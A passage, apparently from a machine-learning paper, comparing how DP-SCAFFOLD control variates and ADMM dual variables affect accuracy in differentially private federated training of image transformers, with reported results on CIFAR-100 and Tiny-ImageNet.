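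Of the variables used in these tests, DP-SCAFFOLD's control variates are the most similar to ADMM's duals, and their results are mixed. In the Swin-Base tests at ε between 1 and 3, they changed accuracy by −0.1 to +2.7 percentage points compared with DP-FedAvg. In separate Swin-Base tests with a fixed amount of noise and equally uneven data, they added 4.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. With another image transformer, ViT-Base, they raised accuracy on unevenly distributed CIFAR-100 data from 13.4% to 64.7%. Nair and colleagues found that the correction works less well when the privacy noise is large, because the noise corrupts the control variates. ADMM's duals also accumulate noisy differences, so they may well have the same weakness at small ε, but these experiments didn't test them.
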